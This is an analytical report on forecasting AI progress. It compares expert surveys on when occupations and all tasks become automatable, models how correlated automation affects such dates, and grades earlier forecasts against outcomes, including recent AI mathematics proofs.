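The step from an SAR to TED-AI has the least evidence behind it. In the model, this step consists of more AI research, so faster research brings TED-AI sooner. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this link. They expect things outside the laboratory to slow AI down, such as collecting data on other kinds of work, which METR did not study. In December 2025, the group itself had described the model's conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough.

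## Forecasts for particular occupations and what they say about general AI

The AI Futures Project starts its forecast with two occupations, software engineer and AI researcher, and moves on to AI that matches top experts at almost everything. Other forecasters have dated the automation of truck driving, surgery and shop work. These dates are easier to picture than a date for general AI, and people often treat one as evidence for the other. An occupation's date usually sets either an earliest or a latest date for general AI, but not both.

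### Four occupations

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 774 respondents answered questions about jobs instead of the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues instructed them to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

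A chart shows the 2023 forecasts without printing the years. But it ranks the milestones by date, so the years for neighbouring tasks help narrow down when each one was expected. Truck driving, for example, is between two tasks that researchers expected in 12 years, so its forecast date is about 2035.

| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2023 | Change in the average wait, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
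| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Between 2031 and 2035 | 3.5 years shorter |
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 | None |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | 6 years shorter |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on where respondents had studied | After surgeon, before 2116 | 22 years shorter |
| Every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 2047 | 12.5 years shorter |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2116 | 37.5 years shorter |

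The last column covers only respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, and leaves out the most extreme answers.

In 2016 researchers thought that truck driving was 11 years from full automation. In 2023 they thought it was 12 years away. The forecast dates for surgeons and retail staff are also later than they were in 2016. The date for AI researchers moved earlier, by 25 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, according to AI Impacts. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys and could already write code and summarise papers, so it makes sense that they changed forecasts for research far more than forecasts for driving.

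All of these dates, like the HLMI date, depend on how the question is worded. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers for retail sales. Respondents who gave a probability for 2043 had a median of 50%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 30% to 90%. Among respondents who named the year the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

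Readers can also mistake the probabilities for shares of the work. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) charts the 2022 answers for a 50-year horizon, with about 90% for truck drivers, 80% for retail salespeople and 50% for surgeons. HolonIQ then comments that half of surgeries and surgeon roles may be automated, but the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do the surgeon's whole job, not a forecast that machines will do half of the operations.

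### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

After the four occupations, respondents named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen. They reached the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) only after that. The 50% date for FAOL is 2116, 69 years after the one for HLMI.

HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, including deciding what to do next, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do the job. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be about as high as the chance of HLMI, or higher. But the combined forecasts give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while in Adamczewski's reconstruction of the same method, FAOL reaches a 20% chance only in 2051 and an 80% chance in 2843.

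AI Impacts randomly assigned some participants the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, so no respondent gave both dates. The two groups' opinions should be about the same on average, so the gap between their dates must come from the questions themselves or from what preceded them. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

Curve-fitting doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap also appears in the raw answers. Among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance, the median was 20 years away for all tasks and 70 years away for all occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance was 50% within 40 years for all tasks and 10% within 50 years for all occupations.

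The 2116 date also poorly describes what most respondents thought. Adamczewski found that their forecasts for 2080 and 2100 fall into two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The average of the two clusters reaches 50% in 2116, but comparatively few people expected even odds at that point.

Adamczewski prefers to treat the two questions as different wordings of one question, and merges the answers with equal weight. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, but says he has little confidence that this is better. The merged date uses all the evidence, which most people who cite the survey don't do. He checked 20 articles that cite it, and seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the FAOL date.

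### Why the two dates differ

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. In the preprint, they list several possible causes, which can be checked against other answers in the survey.

One possible explanation is that respondents had just thought through specific jobs, including one they had chosen for being hard to automate. Between 2022 and 2023, the average wait for that self-chosen job fell by about 32 years and the wait for FAOL by about 38, while the wait for HLMI fell by only 12.5. The margins of error are wide (5 to 59 years for the self-chosen job), but people would produce this pattern if they started from the hardest job they could think of and adjusted from there. The pattern doesn't show whether the FAOL or HLMI date is better, because thinking about a concrete case can correct careless optimism or fix a person's attention on an extreme example.

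Another possible explanation is that respondents took "occupation" to include physical work and "task" to mean something done on a computer, but their other answers fit it poorly. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house by 2040 and drive a truck by 2035, both before HLMI, so adding physical work shouldn't push the date into the next century. When asked which jobs would be automated last, respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers), not manual trades. The sciences followed with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and sport with 39.

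Respondents may also have ignored the instruction and forecast when the machines would be adopted. Some may have counted deployment as part of FAOL, as the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues mistakenly does, but adoption can't easily explain the 69-year gap. Even a lag of four decades, the longest that American factories took to benefit from electricity, would only move the date from 2047 to 2087. Respondents who were thinking of adoption would probably also have given truck drivers a later date than 2035, since hauliers would need years to replace their lorries.

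The HLMI question also included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question did not. Somebody who expects a world war might well give a later date without that assumption. But the questions about the four occupations left it out too, and two of those dates are still in the 2030s.

The job questions are therefore the most likely main cause. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of respondents the job questions before the HLMI question. If that half gave an HLMI date decades later than the other half, it would confirm the explanation and mean that the widely quoted 2047 date depends on respondents not having thought about particular jobs first.

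### When the last job sets the date

Full automation arrives with the last occupation, so its date can be much later than the date for a typical job. Suppose there are only twenty occupations and each has a 90% chance of becoming automatable by 2050. If the twenty outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them happen is

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

If one advance would automate all twenty jobs, and nothing else would automate any of them, the chance that all twenty are automated is 90%. There are many cases in between. For example, there might be a 60% chance that somebody builds a general system that can do all twenty jobs and, if nobody does, a separate 75% chance for each job. Each job still has a 90% chance overall (60% plus three-quarters of the remaining 40%).

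| How the twenty outcomes are linked | All 20 by 2050 | At least 18 of the 20 by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 68% |
| 60% chance of a general system, otherwise 75% for each job | 60% | 64% |
| They stand or fall together | 90% | 90% |

The forecast for each job is the same in every row, so forecasts for single jobs can't show which row is right. In the middle row, the answer comes almost entirely from the chance of the general system, which is what the forecaster wanted to know.

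With more occupations, assuming independence gives absurd results. American employment statistics cover 830 occupations, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. If each had a 99.9% chance of being automated and the outcomes were independent, the chance of automating all 830 would be only 44%. A forecaster who expects FAOL must therefore expect most of the outcomes to share a cause.

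The last column of the table shows how much difference it makes to require all jobs when jobs are independent. Scott Alexander's forecast of AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs leaves out the hardest tenth. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a stricter target because its definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay AGI.

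A single job does provide a limit, because the chance of automating every job by a given year can't be higher than the chance for any one of them. If the chance for surgeons doesn't reach 50% until after 2053, the 50% date for all jobs can't be earlier than that, and neither can the date for HLMI, since surgery consists of tasks. The 2023 dates are inconsistent with this limit, since they put HLMI six years or more before surgeons. The 2016 dates were consistent with it for surgeons (2053, against 2061 for HLMI) but not for AI researchers.

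An early forecast for automating one job is very weak evidence of when general AI will arrive. Full automation can't come before machines can drive trucks, but those machines might be specialised systems that can't do anything else. A forecast that machines will drive trucks by 2035 is therefore compatible with general AI following within a year or taking another century.

### Occupations that could speed up the others

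AI research and the software engineering that supports it are exceptions, because automating them could bring the other dates forward. Suppose that general AI is 24 years away at today's rate of progress, and that some occupation becomes fully automatable after 10 years. That leaves 14 years of progress at today's rate:

| Occupation automated after 10 years | Effect on AI research | General AI arrives after |
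|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | None | 24 years |
| AI researcher | Twice as fast | 17 years |
| AI researcher | Ten times as fast | 11.4 years |

A forecast of when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers can therefore suggest a latest date for general AI as well as an earliest one. The latest date holds only if the research speeds up and its results remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, which people with long timelines usually doubt.

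Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI is accelerating AI research. They suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The AI Futures Project makes the same assumption about what matters most by starting its forecasts from the Automated Coder.

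The surveyed researchers put the jobs in nearly the opposite order. They expect machines to replace AI researchers after surgeons, truck drivers and shop assistants, and they most often named computer and mathematical work as the last to be automated. If they are right, the automation of AI research cannot serve as a leading indicator, because most other jobs will become automatable first.

Part of the conflict comes from the definitions. The survey requires machines to do every part of a researcher's job better and more cheaply than people, but a company's research might become several times faster long before that. Researchers may also overestimate how hard their own job is, as members of any profession might, or they may know about difficulties that outsiders miss. Respondents found it awkward to say when AI researchers would become fully automatable. They skipped that question more often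 than any other in the survey, and about one in ten who saw it left it blank. Their estimate also fell by 22 years within fourteen months, which suggests that few held a firm view.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still train and hire radiologists, and the United States has more of them than it did in 2016. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis.

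Hinton's remark combined claims about a task, a job and employment. Finding a tumour on a scan is a task. The job also involves deciding which scan a patient needs, comparing the result with the patient's history, discussing it with other doctors, carrying out procedures such as biopsies, and taking responsibility for the diagnosis. The number of radiologists a hospital employs depends on all of this work and on how many scans doctors order. Even if AI had met Hinton's deadline for the task, his advice to stop training radiologists would still have been bad.

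In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes the same confusion about the word "exposure". By a widely quoted estimate, language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of American workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. A task counts as directly exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it. The measure covers how far AI can be involved in a job, but it doesn't show that an employer could do without the worker.

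A simple calculation shows how far apart exposure and employment can be. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a worker's tasks, so each unit of work takes 25% less labour. If labour is the only cost and competition passes on the whole saving, the price also falls by 25%. The effect on employment then depends on how strongly customers respond, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand *e*:

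$$\frac{\text{new employment}}{\text{old employment}}=0.75^{\,1-e}$$

| Customers' response to the lower price | Elasticity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| They buy no more than before | 0 | Falls by 25% |
| They buy somewhat more | 0.5 | Falls by 13% |
| They buy a third more | 1 | Stays the same |
| They buy much more | 2 | Rises by 33% |

If cheaper and faster reading leads doctors to order many more scans, radiology could be near the bottom of this table. The calculation no longer applies once machines can do the whole job, because extra demand then doesn't require a person.

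Employment and pay can also move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations full of routine tasks that computers could take over. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%, as the work became more specialised and harder to enter. Inventory work became easier to enter, and employment rose by 175% while wages fell by 13%. A forecaster with a perfect list of the tasks that computers would take over could still have got the direction of both changes wrong.

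Even when a technology makes a job obsolete, people don't all stop doing it at once. A forecaster on the Metaculus hub gives the example of people who process photographic film in the United States, whose number fell by half between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had already replaced most film.

### What economists and forecasters expect for jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published by Karger and colleagues in March 2026, reports forecasts of AI, employment and growth by 69 economists and several other groups. The economists also ranked occupations by how they expected employment to change between 2025 and 2030. The trade publication HCAMag reproduces the ranking in *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The economists were not told to assume a particular speed of AI progress when ranking occupations, so their answers allow for uncertainty about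 the technology.

The ranking measures how far economists agree on whether an occupation will grow or shrink, not by how much. They placed each occupation above or below a marker for zero growth, and its rank depends on how likely they were to place it above. If 95% of them expected one job to shrink by 1% and 60% expected another to shrink by half, the first would rank as the bigger loser. HCAMag's headline uses "could" for its figure of ten million, around 6% of the American labour force, and gives no probability.

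The median forecast on the Metaculus hub is that total American employment will be up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down 4% in 2035. Forecasters also expect median wages to rise, the average working week to be nearly two hours shorter by 2035, and the unemployment rate for new graduates to more than double between 2025 and 2035.

Employment is forecast to fall by only half a percent by 2030, yet Metaculus' median forecast for the first general AI is November of that year. The two forecasts are compatible because employment changes only after companies adopt a capability. Just 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026.

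One forecaster explains the small fall by 2030 with the O-ring theory, an economic idea named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a product is worthless unless every step succeeds, automating most of the steps makes the people who do the rest more valuable. The forecaster also expects new jobs and higher demand for cheaper services. By 2035, the forecaster expects AI to have improved so much that these effects no longer make up for the losses, causing mass unemployment compared with the usual rate of about 4%.

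The forecasts for particular jobs often agree with the measures of exposure. Forecasters expect large falls in the number of lawyers, financial specialists, sales representatives and software developers. Teachers also have high exposure, but forecasters expect their numbers to fall only mildly, because schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers have low exposure because their work is physical, but forecasters expect robots to replace more of them by 2035. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* found that AI experts are far more likely than the public to expect AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers.

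### Tests on thousands of work tasks

Forecasts for occupations have mostly rested on judgement, but researchers can now test AI on tasks from real jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) report early results from an MIT project that does this. They took the tasks listed for each occupation in a US Department of Labor database and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, which removed most purely physical work. They turned these tasks into specific assignments and had more than 40 models do them. People with experience in the job then rated each result from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it. A score of 7 means the work is just good enough to use without edits, and a 9 means it is better than average human work.

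The results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings. For the lower standard, the best fit across all the models is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1.09-0.31\log_{10}t$$

where *p* is the chance of an acceptable result and *t* is the number of minutes a person would need. The table sets this curve beside GPT-5's curve on METR's tasks:

| Time a person needs | GPT-5, METR's tasks | All models, good enough to use | All models, better than average |
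|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 67% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 63% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 56% | 24% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 51% | 21% |

The levels aren't comparable, because the last two columns include old and small models, so the slopes are more useful to compare. On METR's tasks, success falls steeply as the work gets longer, so a better model can suddenly do jobs that were out of reach. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. In their own data, success falls only gently with length, and newer models improve on short and long tasks by about the same amount, which they call a rising tide. If that pattern holds, workers would see AI become gradually more useful for most of what they do, instead of taking over one kind of task after another.

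Success also varied by field, from 47% for legal work to 73% for installation, maintenance and repair. (The latter covers only the part of the job that involves text, such as reports and instructions, and not the repairs.)

On tasks that take a person three to four hours, AI's success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues expect that if this pace continues, success rates will reach 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, at the lower standard. They regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power or progress in algorithms could slow.

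High reliability would take much longer. The failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years in their estimates. Cutting it from 35% to 1% takes slightly more than five halvings, or 12 to 16 years, which puts 99% success between about 2038 and 2042. In work where mistakes have serious consequences, a 95% success rate may save little time, because someone must still check all twenty results to find the one that is bad.

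Each test covers one assignment, but a job requires many, so these percentages are not the share of jobs that AI could do. If a job consisted of twenty tasks and AI succeeded at each 95% of the time, independently, it would complete all twenty without a failure 36% of the time. Mertens and colleagues add that companies face "last mile" costs to fit a general system to their own files, rules and customers, and that adoption could take substantially longer than the gains in capability.

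The results show AI improving at legal, managerial and technical work together, which suggests a shared cause, at least for work done in text. A forecast for one text-based occupation is therefore better evidence about the others than the independent case implies. If AI improved on one kind of task at a time, the jobs in the twenty-occupation example would be closer to independent, and the last one could lag far behind. Surgeons, electricians and truck drivers spend most of their time on tasks that the project left out, so their dates could still be decades later.

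## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the 1960s, one of the field's founders expected machines to match people within twenty years. In 2023, AI researchers expected AI to need decades for some feats of mathematics that it achieved within three years.

| Made | Forecast | Predicted date or value | Outcome |
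|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Herbert Simon: machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Has not happened |
| 1982 | Japan's Fifth Generation project: computers that converse, translate and reason | About 1992 | The project ended without them |
| 2016 | AI researchers: a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Researchers still expected it to take years in 2023 |
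| 2022 | Superforecasters: AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Gold standard in July 2025 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers: AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | September 2026 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Second half of 2025 | LEAP's median expert: AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 | September 2026 |
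| November–December 2025 | LEAP's median expert: best score on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP's median expert: longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability forecast was right or wrong. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence doesn't show they were wrong. A forecaster's mistakes become clear over many forecasts, or when something happens that they thought very unlikely.

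### Simon and the Fifth Generation

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made the 1965 prediction in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. He had some grounds for optimism, because in the 1950s he and Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles by searching through possible steps. But a search that works on a small problem can fail on a slightly larger one. With 30 choices at each step, there are about 24 million sequences of five steps and about 590 trillion sequences of ten. The programs also had no information about the everyday world, which most human work requires.

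Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers with many processors that would draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts and rules. The planners set a target for speed and assumed that machines that met it would be able to hold a conversation or translate a document. The engineers spent more than $400 million and did build fast parallel machines, but the conversational abilities never came. Ordinary workstations also improved so quickly that few customers needed the special hardware.

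Company heads have made similar mistakes more recently. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions, and by September one of the five that had come due was correct. The four misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% hit rate is probably much worse than that of careful forecasters. The annual State of AI Report, which makes forecasts for the following year and later grades them, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. Neither tally shows whether the forecasters were overconfident, because a hit rate such as the report's 48% would be excellent for predictions they considered unlikely but poor for ones they considered nearly certain.

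### Tasks from the researcher surveys

The 2016 survey's short-range forecasts were fairly good overall. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* counts ten of the tasks as achieved by February 2023, compared with the nine the researchers had expected. The forecasts' Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.21. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Moving every date later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, so the group had no strong general bias toward dates that were too early or too late.

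The errors differ by type of task. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and chatbots were writing passable ones by 2023. The overdue tasks are mostly physical, and laundry is the clearest case. Researchers have also moved their forecast for truck driving to a later date.

Few of the dates from the 2023 survey have passed. Grace and colleagues reported at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one. Today's coding agents can easily do the first two. The researchers allowed up to ten years for laundry, so that 2023 forecast isn't late yet.

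### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own *AI 2027* scenario with what had happened. For each prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February 2026 it put the overall figure at about 65%.

The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real problems in software projects. In the scenario, the top score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, and AI was speeding up research less than predicted. The leading company was also at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at $20 billion a year for OpenAI instead of $18 billion.

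The pace converts directly into a date. The scenario came out in April 2025 (2025.25), so an event that it places at time *t* should arrive at

$$2025.25+\frac{t-2025.25}{\text{pace}}$$

At 65% of the scenario's pace, full automation of coding moves from the start of 2027 to late 2027, and superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. By August the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. They also said the scenario was clearly wrong that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and that it misjudged how much the public worries about AI, which they called their biggest error.

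The grade depends a lot on how the authors average the predictions. In February, counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. Time horizons were on schedule against the trajectory the authors had meant to publish, but advanced at 66% of the pace of the one they did publish, which contained an error.

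In August, AI's speed-up of research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario, partly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, or at roughly 125% of its pace. AI research didn't change that much in under three months, so the reversal mostly reflects how hard the speed-up is to measure. Lifland and colleagues are also grading their own work.

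The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade.

### Mathematics

The largest errors in the other direction concern mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. In October 2023, AI researchers thought AI would not be able to solve one for another 27 years.

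AI solved a Millennium Prize problem less than three years later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, so that a smooth flow develops a singularity in finite time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* reports that the work took about 88 hours, used as many as 10,000 agents at once, and cost millions of dollars in computing.

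A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Lean's community certified it the next day.

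The 2023 question was about AI solving such a problem. The Navier–Stokes proof fits that better than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge chose the approach to the latter and Claude carried out much of the rest. LEAP's question also counts substantial help from AI, so either proof is enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the LEAP panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 in late 2025. The panel was far from united, with a quarter of the experts at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower. The past rate of solutions shows how little the median expert expected AI to add. One problem solved in 25 years is about 4% a year, and at that rate the chance of at least one more in fifteen years is

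$$1-0.96^{15}\approx 46\%$$

A forecast of 60% over the same period implies a rate of about 6% a year. The median expert therefore expected solutions with AI to come only somewhat more often than mathematicians had produced them without it. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next Millennium Prize Problem, whenever that happens (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*).

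The first solution changed expectations less than one might think. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested in October that people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

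Tao had a reason for caution. He said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure the proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's account suggests they were right, since the argument combines ideas that nobody had put together before. The mistake was to think that AI was far from being able to help find such a connection.

### Short-range forecasts by panels

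The best-documented scoring covers the 2022 tournament on existential risk. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI on all four of its main measures:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
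| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in hydrogen production and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither the typical member of either group nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

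LEAP's forecasters also underestimated AI progress. For the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The error looks larger than it is because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three different ones.

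The time-horizon forecast was more clearly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 wave, panelists knew that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Reaching 3.4 hours would require a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR estimated in March 2025. If the horizon instead doubled every 3.5 months, as METR measured for recent models, it would reach about eight hours by the end of the year. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which is later than even the seven-month trend implies. A model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes appeared in METR's results three days before the survey closed.

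Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, surveyed around the start of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
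| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting values and made forecasting easier for a few respondents than the table implies. Revenue growth surprised many respondents, who had expected revenue to keep doubling or tripling each year, when in fact it grew nearly fivefold. Even people who expected transformative AI within five years underestimated how quickly revenue would grow.

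### Why narrow hits are weak evidence about general AI

These results favour forecasters who expect fast progress, but each covers only a year or two. Few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates, and most of those that have, like Simon's, are too old to reflect knowledge of current systems. The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. So far, participants' short-run accuracy has had no significant relationship with their views on long-run risk.

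The 2025 survey shows why a good short-range record may not help identify the better long-range forecasts. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about equally well, with a small and statistically insignificant advantage for the later group. If both groups gave similar probabilities to what happened, the outcome isn't evidence for one group's date over the other's. Some people with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think the scores are weak evidence of general ability.

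Several hits may also amount to one. If the superforecasters' four probabilities in the tournament table were for independent events, the chance of all four would be

$$0.093\times0.072\times0.201\times0.023\approx 0.00003$$

or about 1 in 32,000, and their view of AI would be in ruins. But the same improvements in language models produced all four results. If the events stood or fell together, the chance would be that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, though it is closer to one surprise about language models than to four separate failures.

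AI can also reach a milestone without the ability people expected to come with it. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it was a fast search built for one game, so the win brought machines no closer to doing other work. In 2025 AI passed the human expert's score on RE-Bench, but the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines.

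In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check to be about four times as long as on METR's task suite. It now seems to be about twenty times as long. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon is only a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. A forecaster who looks only at the easily checked tasks would therefore estimate a time horizon at least forty times longer than one who looks only at ordinary work.

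Lean checks every step of a proof, so proving the Riemann hypothesis is one of the checkable tasks. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, disagrees about how much this matters. He argues that the methods should carry over to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Yudkowsky could be right about AI research even if AI still struggles with tasks like planning a wedding. In that case, the proof is better evidence for an early Superhuman AI Researcher than for early HLMI.

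A broader forecast is about to come due. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected AI by late 2026 or early 2027 with abilities that match Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt this forecast. The Riemann proof meets Anthropic's standard for mathematics. Biology will be a harder test, because a computer can't check most of its results and experiments take time.

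## Why forecasters who see the same evidence give different dates

Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI by early 2027 is near the early end of a range that runs past the middle of the century. People at both ends know the field well and have read most of the same results. The table lists some of their clearest statements and the event each forecaster meant.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Event | Expectation |
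|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | A disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of a government | A "reasonable chance" within six months |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten |
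| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2025 | AGI | Just after 2030 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists | April 2025 | AI transforms the economy and society | Decades |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | March 2024 | Human-level AI | At least ten years, probably much longer |

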